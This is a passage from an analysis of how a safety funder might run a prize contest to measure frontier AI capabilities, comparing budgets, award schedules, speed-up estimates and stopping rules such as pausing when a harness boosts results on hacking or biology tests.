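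**Model testing** covers 20 full runs at $26,000, perhaps 12 for new models in a standard setup and eight for the entrants' best harnesses. The open contest's budget covers only three. This is the most important difference between the two budgets, because each run is a chance to learn about a frontier model.

**Awards** are paid on fixed dates, following the finding that these are safe. For sponsors who know little about their contest in advance, one simple scheme that Lemus and Marshall recommend is to pay a quarter of the money to the leader about two-thirds of the way through and the rest at the end. Here that means $100,000 and then $300,000. Half of each payment goes to the entry that adds most to a model's hidden score, and the other half goes to $10,000 awards for separate findings that the evaluators confirm.

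**Reserve** is enough to replace all 120 semi-private problems after a leak and test the new ones on people, at a cost of $240,000.

With the earlier central values, including a leverage of 5, the open contest's awards would bring frontier progress forward by about 43 minutes. The warning contest's awards would bring it forward by about 13 minutes, or about 3 if secrecy reduces the share of effort that transfers to the frontier from a half to a tenth. Secrecy won't be perfect, because a developer who learns that its model can do much better may work out how. But all these figures are small, so speed-up is a poor basis for choosing between the two contests.

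A better reason to choose the warning contest is that it would spread less capability. The open contest would give every small developer a set of working programs, while the warning contest would give them a published score and, at most, a method six months old. The open contest would also attract more newcomers and show more clearly what people can run at home. A funder who mainly wants to know what people can run at home should choose the open contest or add a small offline track to the warning contest.

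#### Stopping rules

Sponsors usually keep wide freedom to change their minds. ARC Prize's rules allow it to give more or fewer awards than it announced, and for the 2025 trial contest it reserved the right to change the prize terms at any time. This is riskier for entrants who can't publish, because the award may be all they get for their work. A safety funder should instead announce a few specific conditions for stopping, with thresholds like these:

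- **Nobody would act.** The contest does not open unless at least three agencies or companies have said in writing what they would do at a given score.
- **The problems have leaked.** If systems score more than ten points higher on the semi-private problems than on newly written ones of the same difficulty, the sponsor withdraws the old set and suspends awards until it has a replacement.
- **A method is dangerous.** Evaluators try each leading harness on private tests of hacking and biology. If it raises a model's results there by more than an agreed margin, they seal the method and the sponsor pauses the contest.
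- **The test is too easy.** When models from two developers pass 90%, the sponsor stops paying for runs and either writes harder problems or closes the contest.
- **Too few people enter.** If fewer than ten usable entries have arrived by the halfway point, the remaining award money pays for testers under contract.

If the sponsor stops the contest because a method is dangerous, it should still pay the entrant in full. Otherwise, anyone who finds something alarming has a reason to hide it from the evaluators.
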